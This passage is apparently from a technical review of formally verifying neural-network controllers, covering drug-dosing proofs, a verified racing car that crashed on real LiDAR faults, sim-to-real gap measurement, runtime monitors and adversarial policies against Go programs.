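In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) describes a general way to organise such proofs. First, a verifier proves a property of the network. Next, a proof shows that this property still holds in real units, such as metres or milligrams, once the program has converted the inputs and outputs. Finally, a proof assistant shows that any controller with this property keeps the whole system safe. Because the last step applies to any such controller, engineers who retrain the network only need to run the verifier again.

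Vancomycert follows this pattern with Marabou and the proof assistant Rocq. A language called Vehicle translates a single specification into both queries for Marabou and definitions for Rocq. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, and the dosing rule is linear because the exponentials have fixed values for a given patient. These values are usually irrational, so the user supplies upper and lower bounds for each.

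These bounds are easy to use the wrong way round, and doing so underestimates the peak. The paper's explanation contains this mistake, but the full specification in the appendix is correct.

Marabou also cannot handle strict inequalities. To prove that the total is at most 20, it would have to search for totals strictly above 20. Sirman and colleagues therefore ask it to prove that the total is strictly below the limit, which is impossible if the concentration is already at the limit. For the top 1% of the range, they require the network to output less than a tiny amount, and the proof counts any such dose as zero. A real system would have to skip these doses.

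The table shows what supports each part of the argument.

| Part of the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| The network follows the dosing rule | Marabou's answer, which Rocq accepts as an axiom |
| The bounds on the exponentials are correct | Left to Rocq |
| The dosing rule keeps the total within the limit | A proof in Rocq |
| The measured concentration is correct | An assumption |
| The patient follows the equation, with constant V, kₐ and kₑ | An assumption |

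Rocq adds Marabou's answer to the proof as an axiom, without checking it. A bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore make the final theorem false, even though Rocq had checked everything else. Marabou can produce proofs, but Vehicle does not yet pass them on. Sirman and colleagues hope to have Vehicle supply proofs that Rocq can check.

### Adding a faulty sensor

Vancomycert has no observation adversary, and a false reading can cause an overdose. Suppose the true concentration is 16 milligrams per litre but the sensor reads 4. The dosing rule then allows a dose of 1,600 milligrams. If the body has fully absorbed the earlier doses, the concentration peaks at 25, well above the limit of 20.

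A stricter rule could prevent this if the error has a known limit. If the reading can be too low by at most 1, the network has to satisfy

(reading + 1) + D/100 ≤ 20

and give nothing when the reading is 19 or more. At a reading of 8, the largest dose falls from 1,200 to 1,100 milligrams. The rule is still linear, so Marabou could check it, and the argument from one dose to the next still works. The result would be a safety certificate against an observation adversary with no limit on the horizon, although it would hold only for the model patient.

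### What a checker cannot confirm

A proof checker takes the model, the perturbation set and the network from its user, and it cannot verify that they match the real system.

The proof can be correct even when the patient model is wrong. With no drug in the blood, the illustrative dosing rule allows 2,000 milligrams, which peaks at exactly 20 milligrams per litre in the model. The same dose peaks at 25 if the patient's actual volume is 40 litres instead of 50, and at about 25 if the volume is right but the body eliminates the drug half as fast as the model assumes. Elimination could slow down during treatment, since vancomycin can damage the kidneys, which remove it.

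The specification uses one value of V for a patient, although the simulator that generated the training data adjusts the volume for age and weight. Sirman and colleagues kept V fixed because a volume that varied with the network's inputs would make the dosing rule nonlinear. The model also describes a drug taken by mouth, but hospitals usually give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it.

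The verifier also covers only inputs with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white blood cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre. The proof still holds if these values change during treatment, as long as they stay within the ranges. But many healthy adults have counts below 7.5 thousand, so a patient's count may fall below the covered range as they recover.

The same applies to the perturbation set. For the car in its lane, no checker can rule out that an attacker with a radio transmitter could shift the GPS position by more than the assumed 10 centimetres.

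Finally, the network that runs may differ from the one in the proof. Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation does not define every operation precisely. People still convert networks to this format largely by hand. Other code usually rescales inputs before they reach the network, and a wrong scaling factor could affect every decision. A graphics card may also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues also cite a 6% difference in accuracy between entire image-recognition pipelines, including the cameras and image processing.

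Verifying the deployed code itself would avoid some of these problems, but existing software verifiers have difficulty with the size and complexity of neural network code. Another option is to use networks that compute only with integers, since integer addition gives the same result in any order, but verifying them requires different methods from those Marabou and α,β-CROWN use for real numbers.

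## A verified racing car tested on a real track

Most of the certified policies described so far have run only in simulation. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) compared proofs with physical tests. They trained neural networks to steer a small racing car, tried to prove that each one would take a hallway corner safely, and then drove the real car around the corner 240 times. The car finished 109 of 120 runs without hitting a wall when most of the hallway's reflective surfaces were covered, but only 72 of 120 when they were uncovered. In the uncovered runs, one controller with a proof of safety crashed every time.

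### The car and its two models

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale car built for an autonomous racing competition. It navigates with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by laser, typically along 1,081 rays spread over 270 degrees. The track is a square of hallways with right-angle turns. The throttle stays constant, so the policy controls only the steering angle δ, which it sets ten times a second to at most 15 degrees either way.

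The proof needs a model of how the car moves and a model of what it sees. The first has four variables, the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = v tan δ / 0.45, v̇ = 1.633(2.4 − v).

A dot means the rate of change, and the numbers come from fitting the model to the real car. The top speed is 2.4 metres per second. At full steering the model car turns in a circle of radius 1.7 metres, so a right-angle turn at top speed takes about 1.1 seconds, or 11 decisions.

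The second model computes each LiDAR reading from the car's position and heading. If a wall is d metres away and a ray leaves at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos φ, up to a maximum of 5 metres. Readings are hard to bound for rays that run along the hallway. With the wall 0.75 metres away, the reading is 4.32 metres at 80 degrees and 4.79 metres at 81 degrees, so one degree of uncertainty in the heading creates almost half a metre of uncertainty in the reading.

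This model gives exactly one reading per ray in each state. It has no perturbation set, so the proofs don't cover adversarial changes to the observations or ordinary sensor noise.

Ivanov and colleagues trained 16 networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. The agent earned 10 points per step and lost 100 for a crash. It also received a small penalty for sharp steering on the straights, because smooth policies are easier to verify. Each network had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons. Twelve of the networks used 21 LiDAR rays, and the other four used 41 or 61.

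### How Verisig follows the car

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues introduced the verifier, Verisig, in an earlier paper of the same name (2018). Verisig turns the neural network into a set of differential equations so that a tool made for physical systems can analyse the network and the car together.

The networks use the activation function tanh, which has a simple derivative, 1 − tanh². For a neuron with input z, Verisig introduces an artificial time t that runs from 0 to 1 and defines g(t) = tanh(tz). This function starts at 0, obeys the equation

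dg/dt = z(1 − g²),

and equals the neuron's output, tanh(z), at t = 1. If z lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, following all the solutions at once shows that the output lies between 0.38 and 0.54.

Each layer of the network becomes one mode of a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden switches. When the artificial time reaches 1, the system switches to the next layer, computes that layer's inputs and resets the clock. After the last layer, the steering angle goes to the car's equations, which run for a tenth of a second of real time.

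A second program, Flow\*, computes the states the combined system can reach. It describes them with Taylor models, each a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error. The polynomials preserve how variables depend on each other, information that interval arithmetic lost for the car in its lane.

Ivanov and colleagues first tested Verisig on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. They proved that their policy earns a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. The proof failed between −0.60 and −0.59, and a simulation from −0.60 earned only 88. As with the racing car, the equations were known and there was no attacker.

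### Ten proofs for twelve controllers

The racing car may start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway. Verisig checks whether the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, or 70 decisions, which is long enough to turn one corner and get about halfway down the next hallway. It first splits the strip into intervals of 0.5 centimetres. If the bounds are too loose, it uses intervals of 0.2 centimetres and then 0.1.

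The table covers the twelve controllers with 21 rays. Computing time is the average time per interval multiplied by the number of intervals. The last two columns give the number of safe runs out of ten.

| Controller | Interval width | Computing time | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 115 h | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 63 h | 9 | 2 |
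| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | No proof | – | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 466 h | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 453 h | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | No proof | – | 9 | 0 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 53 h | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 90 h | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 96 h | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 255 h | 9 | 9 |
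| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 235 h | 9 | 5 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 151 h | 9 | 9 |

Ivanov and colleagues put Verisig's limit at around 40 rays. This figure is based on one network with 41 rays and 64 neurons per layer. The proof for that network is incomplete, because Verisig was still checking two of the 100 intervals after 24 hours. It could not handle the larger network with 41 rays or either of the networks with 61. A full scan has 26 times as many rays as the network Verisig nearly verified.

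The neural networks took up only 5% to 20% of the computing time, and most of the rest went into the models of the car and the LiDAR. A ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and each wall needs its own formula, so Verisig has to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

A missing proof is weak evidence about a controller. In the 2019 preprint of *Case Study*, five of the twelve controllers had no proof. Three of those five had proofs in the published paper, and their track results were unchanged.

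### Did the proofs predict safe driving?

In the covered hallway, the ten verified controllers finished 90 of 100 runs, and the two unverified ones finished 19 of 20. These results support the claim that controllers proved safe in the model were usually safe in a hallway that closely resembled it. They don't support Ivanov and colleagues' stronger conclusion that verification was "strongly correlated with safe performance" there, because two unverified controllers are too few to establish a correlation and these two did no worse than the verified ones.

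In the uncovered hallway, the verified controllers finished 64 of 100 runs and the unverified ones finished 8 of 20, all eight by the same controller. The training algorithm predicted success better than verification did, since TD3 controllers finished 50 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers 22 of 60.

The interval width might also have been a warning sign, since Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs narrower intervals is less robust to input changes. Controllers that could be verified with 0.5-centimetre intervals finished 52 of 70 uncovered runs, compared with 12 of 30 for those that needed 0.2-centimetre intervals. But the 0.5-centimetre group includes all six TD3 controllers, so the training algorithm may explain the difference. Among the DDPG controllers, the one verified with wide intervals finished only two runs, while one that needed narrow intervals finished eight.

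One entry in the table is doubtful. The published paper gives five safe uncovered runs for the second TD3 controller with 128 neurons, but the preprint gives nine. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which reused the recorded runs, also gives that controller a 90% success rate. If nine is correct, the uncovered total is 76 instead of 72.

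### Why verified cars crashed

The main cause was faulty LiDAR readings. When a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor may report that nothing is there. A wall 0.75 metres away then appears to be 5 metres away, and several such readings in a row look like a gap in the wall. The policy's input is only 21 rays, so five faulty ones corrupt almost a quarter of it.

The evidence for this explanation is good. Covering the surfaces changed the readings but not the car, the controllers or the shape of the hallway, and crashes fell from 48 to 11. Ivanov and colleagues also reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five rays at random near the corner. In those simulations, the first DDPG controller with 64 neurons was safe in 24% of runs and the second with 128 neurons in 51%, while the first TD3 controllers with 64 and 128 neurons were safe in 75% and 83%. On the real track, these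 four controllers finished 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten, respectively.

They blame LiDAR faults for the remaining 11 crashes too, since they could not cover every reflective surface. Smaller sensor errors probably mattered less. When the car was standing still, more than 90% of the rays that were not reflected came within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. The proofs do not allow for even a 5-centimetre error, but most runs in the hallway with covered surfaces were safe despite such errors.

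The effect of errors in the motion model is less clear, because no experiment isolated them. The model leaves out the slip angle, the difference between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of mass moves. According to the full formula, this angle can reach 7.6 degrees. Ivanov and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference to predictions, which is plausible because the simplified equations describe the middle of the rear axle almost exactly. They also note that worst-case bounds on the model's error could be obtained, but do not provide any.

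The shape of the track is an unlikely cause, because the real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one. However, the proofs cover only a single right turn, which the car approaches from a starting strip where it has not yet reached top speed. The car is already moving fast when it reaches the second corner, so the same proof does not apply there. The hallway is also empty. Pearce, Yang and Pinisetty (2021), in *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, point out that one of these controllers could hit a car ahead, because it learned only to avoid the track's walls.

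Raising ε enough to cover the reflections would leave the policy with almost no information, because a single bad ray can be wrong by more than 4 metres and ε would allow that error on every ray. A better perturbation set would let a few rays jump to 5 metres and keep the rest accurate. But verification would then have to cover 20,349 ways to choose five rays out of 21, and the choice can change at each of the 70 steps.

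Ivanov and colleagues also could not train a network that coped with missing rays, even when they used standard ways to prepare a policy for the real world, varying the starting conditions and adding measurement noise during training. They suggest networks with memory, which could use earlier scans to help fill the gaps.

### What ten runs per controller can show

Ten runs are enough to show that a proof can fail to carry over to a real track. If the first DDPG controller had been safe in even 26% of uncovered runs, ten crashes in a row would have had only a 5% chance. By the same calculation, a controller that finished all ten covered runs could still have a crash rate of up to 26%, with 95% confidence.

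Pooling the runs gives more precise averages, but all the runs come from one car, one LiDAR unit and one hallway. The difference between DDPG and TD3 is also based on only six networks of each type, and the DDPG networks differed widely from one another. A larger comparison would need many more controllers without proofs, preferably including some known to be unsafe in the model.

### Faster proofs and a model of the faults

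The next versions of Verisig made verification faster. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) passes Taylor models directly through each neuron and uses two techniques to keep the error intervals small. One rotates the set of possible values so that a box fits it more tightly. The other replaces a set that has a large error interval with a slightly larger set described entirely by polynomials, because errors grow more slowly in that form. On one processor core, the new version took 3,654 seconds to verify a racing-car controller from a single half-centimetre interval, compared with 52,021 seconds for the older Verisig. The controller still used only 21 rays.

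Waite and colleagues then modelled the reflections by training a neural network on 115 of the recorded runs to predict, from the car's position and the scan it should receive, which rays would fail. Adding this fault model to the simulator gave roughly the right crash rates for four of the original controllers. They had been safe in 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% of real runs, and were safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of simulated ones, so the fault model was somewhat too optimistic in all four cases. It was also trained on every available run, which left no separate test data.

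They then trained another network, called a denoiser, to restore the missing readings before they reach the controller. They used Verisig to prove that the second TD3 controller with 64 neurons, combined with the denoiser, takes the corner safely when rays fail as the fault model predicts. The proof covers the same 20-centimetre strip but required 8,236 intervals, which took an average of three hours each. They spread the 2.8 years of computing over a server with 95 cores.

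This proof comes much closer to the conditions in which the cars crashed, but it covers only the faults that the model predicts. A metal cabinet moved into the hallway could cause faults that the model does not predict. Waite and colleagues left testing the denoiser on the real car to future work. They also describe all four reused controllers as "pre-verified", although Verisig had not finished its proof for two of them, including one that crashed in all ten uncovered runs.

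Later studies of the car have mostly used simulation. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines Verisig with statistical limits on perception errors, for a car steered by a simple hand-written rule. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tests a monitor on one of the DDPG controllers with three or five rays missing. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work with controllers that plan by gradient descent, tested on a simulated quadrotor and cartpole.

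### Other comparisons between models and systems

Proving a controller safe can also expose a mismatch before anyone builds a vehicle. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a simulated highway car with a neural network controller avoids collisions in a single lane for an unlimited time, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. In the process, they found that the benchmark's written specification disagreed with its simulator. They tried to fix the inconsistencies and found numerous counterexamples that pointed to problems in the training environment.

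A few recent studies have tested controllers with some kind of guarantee on hardware, such as Ma and colleagues' miniature car and Shen and Chou's block-pushing robot. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) is another such study. Its method trains a controller while gradually enlarging the region of states from which the controller has to operate safely, and checks that region statistically.

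For Cartpole, the resulting region was about six times as large as a mathematically certified one, and for a 3D quadrotor it was 224 times as large. In physical experiments, which included severe changes to the dynamics, the controllers consistently outperformed both learned and conventional baselines. Curcio and colleagues also found that a larger verified region indicated a better policy, which could help engineers choose between controllers before deployment. However, the guarantee for these larger regions is only statistical, so it is weaker than a mathematical certificate.

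## Measuring the simulation gap and monitoring a certificate after deployment

In the racing-car experiments, the simulation gap became visible only when cars hit walls. Engineers can instead measure how far a robot's behavior departs from its model, add that difference to the model as a disturbance, and verify the policy against the result. They can also keep checking a certificate while the policy runs and switch to a safer policy if a check fails.

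### Measuring the gap on two robots

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap for a four-legged robot and for the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. They modelled both kinds of robot as a point that drives forwards and turns. In each trial, they sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its state one model step later with the model's prediction. Their estimate of the gap, Λ, is the largest difference over N trials.

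After 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of new trials would exceed the largest difference so far. This is because each trial has a 1% chance of producing a difference in the top 1% of those that could occur, so the chance that N trials produce none is 0.99^N, which is 4.9% for N = 300.

The same arithmetic applies to crashes, as it did to the racing car's ten runs per controller, so 300 successes in a row support a failure rate below about 1%. For larger numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs:

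| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single crash in 300 runs would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

For the Robotarium, 600 trials gave a gap of 0.198, which at most 0.5% of new trials should exceed. Results from a larger set of 2,400 trials were consistent with this. For the four-legged robot, Akella and colleagues ran only 100 trials, so the limit on the share of new trials that should exceed the gap is 3%.

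They then simulated each controller in the model, adding a random disturbance of up to Λ at every step. Each run placed the obstacles and goals differently and lasted up to 200 steps. The final controllers passed 300 runs, which supports a success rate of at least 99% in the disturbed model. Akella and colleagues had tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot, which makes it more likely that a bad one passed by luck. However, a further check with 20,000 simulated runs supported the result.

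On the hardware, the controllers completed all 40 runs in the Robotarium and all ten on the four-legged robot. These runs alone support failure rates below 7.2% and 26%, respectively, so any claim of 99% on the real robots depends on the link between the measured gap and the simulated runs.

That link is weaker than the two separate guarantees suggest, because the gap covers one step and a run has up to 200. If each step independently had a 0.5% chance of exceeding Λ, all 200 steps would stay within it only 37% of the time. At the four-legged robot's 3% per step, they would do so 0.2% of the time. Akella and colleagues write only that a controller that does well in the disturbed model "should likely" do well on hardware.

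The simulated runs also don't cover the worst case, because random disturbances mostly cancel out. The figure of 0.198 combines position in metres with heading in radians. In one step, a Robotarium robot can drive at most 7 millimetres and turn at most 0.1 radians, so the disturbance can be larger than the movement it is added to. Ten disturbances of 0.198 in the same direction could shift the simulated robot by almost two metres, the width of its arena. Real errors may add up in this way, for example if a worn wheel always pulls the robot to the left.

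The gap also depends on the robot's environment. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, a January 2022 study of a walking robot, found that its method could distinguish environments by the size of their gaps.

### A gap that depends on the state

If the simulation gap is given as a single number, the verifier must assume the largest error everywhere. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) replaces that number with a function of the state and the action. The method runs each sampled state and action 1,000 times in a simulator, averages the resulting next states, and compares the average with the model's prediction. It then fits a function that lies above all these differences and adds a margin for sampling error and for the states between the samples.

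The main test used a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier version of the method, which ignored randomness in the simulator, produced a controller that crashed in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting state, while the new controller crashed in none. The improvement must come from accounting for randomness, because the fitted gap for the TurtleBot hardly varies with the state or the action.

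The guarantee is narrower than this result because it limits the error only in the *average* next state, so individual runs can stray from the robot's average path. Sangeerth and colleagues state that it holds with 95.95% probability, but putting their printed variance limits into their own formula gives only about 57%, so at least one printed number must be wrong. The proof also bounds the chance of a bad average at only one sampled state and action, while the claim covers all the sampled states and actions at once.

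The experiment measured the gap between a set of equations and a more detailed simulator. It did not use a real robot, so the gap between that simulator and a physical TurtleBot remains unknown. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure the gap with real-world data.

### Why trials say little about an attacker

Like conformal prediction, all these bounds assume that future conditions come from the same distribution as the trials. This assumption can fail even without an attacker. For example, trials in the racing car's covered hallway would not have revealed the LiDAR faults in the uncovered one.

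Random trials can bound a robot's failure rate under random conditions, but not under attack, because an attacker chooses the conditions deliberately. Suppose a robot fails from one starting position in a thousand. It has a 74% chance of completing 300 random trials without a failure, and an ordinary user will see about one failure in a thousand runs. An attacker who finds the bad position can make the robot fail every time. Policy smoothing also starts from sampled episodes, but a theorem extends its estimate to attacked episodes.

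A robustness certificate could still include a measured gap if the verifier took the worst case over every disturbance up to Λ, as CAROL does with its error margin. The attacker could then no longer benefit from choosing the direction of the error. As with CAROL, though, the attacker could still steer the robot into states where the model is less accurate than it was in the trials.

### Checking a certificate while the system runs

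Verifying a barrier function in advance means checking every state, including many the system will never visit. The grid needed to cover the whole state space grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Checking a grid along a single path avoids this exponential growth.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check only the states that the system could reach soon. Their monitor runs alongside the controller and treats it as a black box, using only the limits on its commands, such as a spacecraft's maximum thrust. At each time step, it does the following:

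1. Read the current state and compute a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set horizon.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, let the controller continue.
3. If it does, search between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where the barrier function is zero. This is the boundary that the system must not cross.
4. Check the barrier conditions around that point, then in neighbouring parts of the boundary that lie inside the region.
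5. If any check fails, raise a warning and trigger a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

The fourth operation is fast because the barrier function is a ReLU network, so in any region where the same neurons stay active, a program can check the conditions by solving a small set of linear inequalities. The monitor moves from one region to the next by switching a single neuron on or off.

The horizon must be long enough for the fail-safe to act. If a vehicle needs two seconds to stop and the monitor reads its state every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds allow one interval for the check to run and one for the wait until the next result. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the warning then always comes at least two seconds before the system enters a region where the certificate is invalid, if every check finishes within 0.1 seconds.

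The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit, with six state variables and linearised equations of motion. The tool SEEV checked four barrier networks, which serve as the certificates, in advance. It proved two small networks valid in 50 and 253 seconds and found a violation in the largest in six seconds. After two hours, it had not returned a result for the fourth, which had eight layers of 16 neurons.

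The monitor raised no warnings for the two valid certificates. It found violations in the certificate that SEEV could not decide, so that certificate was also invalid. For the largest network, it raised warnings in 5 of 323 runs with a four-second horizon and in 181 with a 20-second horizon. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, within the 100-millisecond control interval. But the theorem holds only if every check finishes on time, which the average doesn't establish. Checks can take longer near the boundary, where the region contains more pieces of the network.

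A warning means the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, but the satellite might have stayed safe anyway. A longer horizon therefore gives earlier warnings but also more unnecessary ones. Henzinger and colleagues add that a fail-safe may not react in time if the system is close to the edge of the certified region.

The monitor uses the system's equations to predict which states the system can reach, so its guarantee still depends on those equations being accurate. Checking whether each new state falls inside its predicted region would test the equations, but the published algorithm doesn't do this. The monitor also needs a correct reading of the current state. To cover an adversary that perturbs observations by up to ε, it would have to start its prediction from all states within ε of the observation, which would enlarge the predicted region and increase the number of warnings.

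### A fallback policy that reaches the goal

Triggering a fail-safe only helps if a suitable backup exists. In the Simplex architecture, a long-established design in control engineering, an unverified controller runs until a monitor predicts a loss of safety, and a certified backup then takes over. CALF-Wrapper, the method in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026), instead uses a backup to guarantee that the system eventually reaches a goal and stays there.

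It needs a fallback policy that is known to reach the goal, even if it does so slowly, and a trained policy that usually earns more reward. It also uses the trained policy's critic, the network that estimates future reward from each state. The wrapper remembers a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step outside the goal, it chooses a policy as follows:

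- If the critic's estimate exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount ν, the trained policy acts and the estimate becomes the new reference.
- Otherwise, the trained policy still acts with a small probability, which shrinks over time.
- In all other cases, the fallback policy acts.

The proof bounds the number of times the trained policy can act. Suppose the critic's estimate starts at −100 and cannot exceed 0, and ν is 1. The reference can then rise at most 100 times. If the probability of a random exception starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 1% per step, there are at most 50 exceptions on average. The trained policy therefore acts only a finite number of times, after which the fallback policy stays in control and brings the system to the goal.

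This argument only needs the critic's values to have an upper limit, which the wrapper can enforce by cutting off higher values, so the critic doesn't have to be accurate. But the fallback policy must work from every state in which the trained policy might leave the system. Malaniya and colleagues assume this and do not prove it for a particular controller.

The basic guarantee does not limit how long the system takes to reach the goal. If the exceptions fade very slowly, the wrapper behaves almost exactly like the trained policy on a short run, and the fallback might not take over before the run ends. A second theorem bounds the time to reach the goal with a stated probability, under a stronger assumption about how quickly the fallback approaches it. Neither theorem rules out collisions along the way, because the wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of safety constraints.

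Malaniya and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments, including a swinging pendulum and an underwater vehicle, and report that it reached the goal 100% of the time. They did not test it against an adversary that falsifies observations. The counting argument would still hold against such an adversary, because false observations cannot push the critic above its upper limit. But the fallback policy would then have to reach the goal despite the false observations, and that robustness guarantee would need a separate proof.

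### Training on the states in between

Other methods use sampled runs to find weak points before deployment. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) fits two barrier functions, one cautious and one generous, to 1,000 runs of a trained policy. States that only the generous function classifies as safe are "tentatively unsafe". A generative network produces more of these states, and the policy then gets additional training from starting points that lead to them.

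The method gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a run violates the safety constraints, with 99.9% confidence:

| Task | Before further training | After ordinary further training | After training on generated states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 20% to 45% | 9% to 18% |
| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 21% to 43% | 10% to 15% |

The upper bounds fell by more than half, while the average reward rose on both tasks. But a policy that may violate its constraints in 15% or 18% of runs is still far from safe. The barrier functions are more useful for showing where to train, since they don't make the bounds especially tight. If 130 of 1,000 runs failed, an ordinary confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 10% to 17%, which is narrower than the final interval for Ant.

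The assumption that training runs are representative of deployment runs is the one most likely to fail when a policy is under attack, though Prashant and Easwaran call it a "trivial assumption."

### Go programs beaten by legal moves

The adversaries described so far alter what a policy observes. In the board game Go, an opponent can defeat a policy without doing so. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. (Tony Wang is not the Wang who worked on CAMP.) The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. During a game, they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

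KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacking program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes rather than to play Go well, so it beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

The main attack, called the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until the attacker can capture the whole group. The attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. The attack still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human experts have also learned to carry out the attack unaided.

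Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

- KataGo's developer had added cyclic positions to its training data, starting in December 2022.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds.
- They also trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture that processes the board differently from KataGo's convolutional network.

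Each row of the table shows how often an attacker beat a defended program. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research institute FAR.AI, and the other figures come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Attack | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% |
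| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 27% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic | 81% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% |

In the gift attack, which is different from the cyclic attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Its discovery suggests that KataGo would still be beatable even if the cyclic weakness were completely removed.

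The defences made attacks harder. The program trained for nine rounds usually beat all the attackers it had already faced, and the new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. But that attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but defending against an attacker that can adapt remains unsolved. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or with methods that keep a varied population of opponents.

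News reports from the summer of 2026 describe two different ways for humans to beat Go programs. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July. He played conventionally and, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, in the first two games. In August, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former champion Ke Jie said that a person can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing confusing, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. His claim fits the published attacks, but he offered no game records.

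### What a certificate for Go would have to cover

A perturbation set does not help here, because KataGo always observes the true board. With ε = 0, every per-decision certificate holds trivially, but KataGo still loses because it chooses a bad move.

The opponent is part of the environment, since its reply determines the next position that KataGo faces. A useful certificate would therefore have to state that

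P(π wins against σ) ≥ c for every strategy σ that makes only legal moves.

Testing against ordinary opponents cannot establish this. ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. By the earlier arithmetic, that supports a loss rate below 14% against players like them. The cyclic attack also works on ELF OpenGo, although the attacker loses to players far weaker than those professionals.

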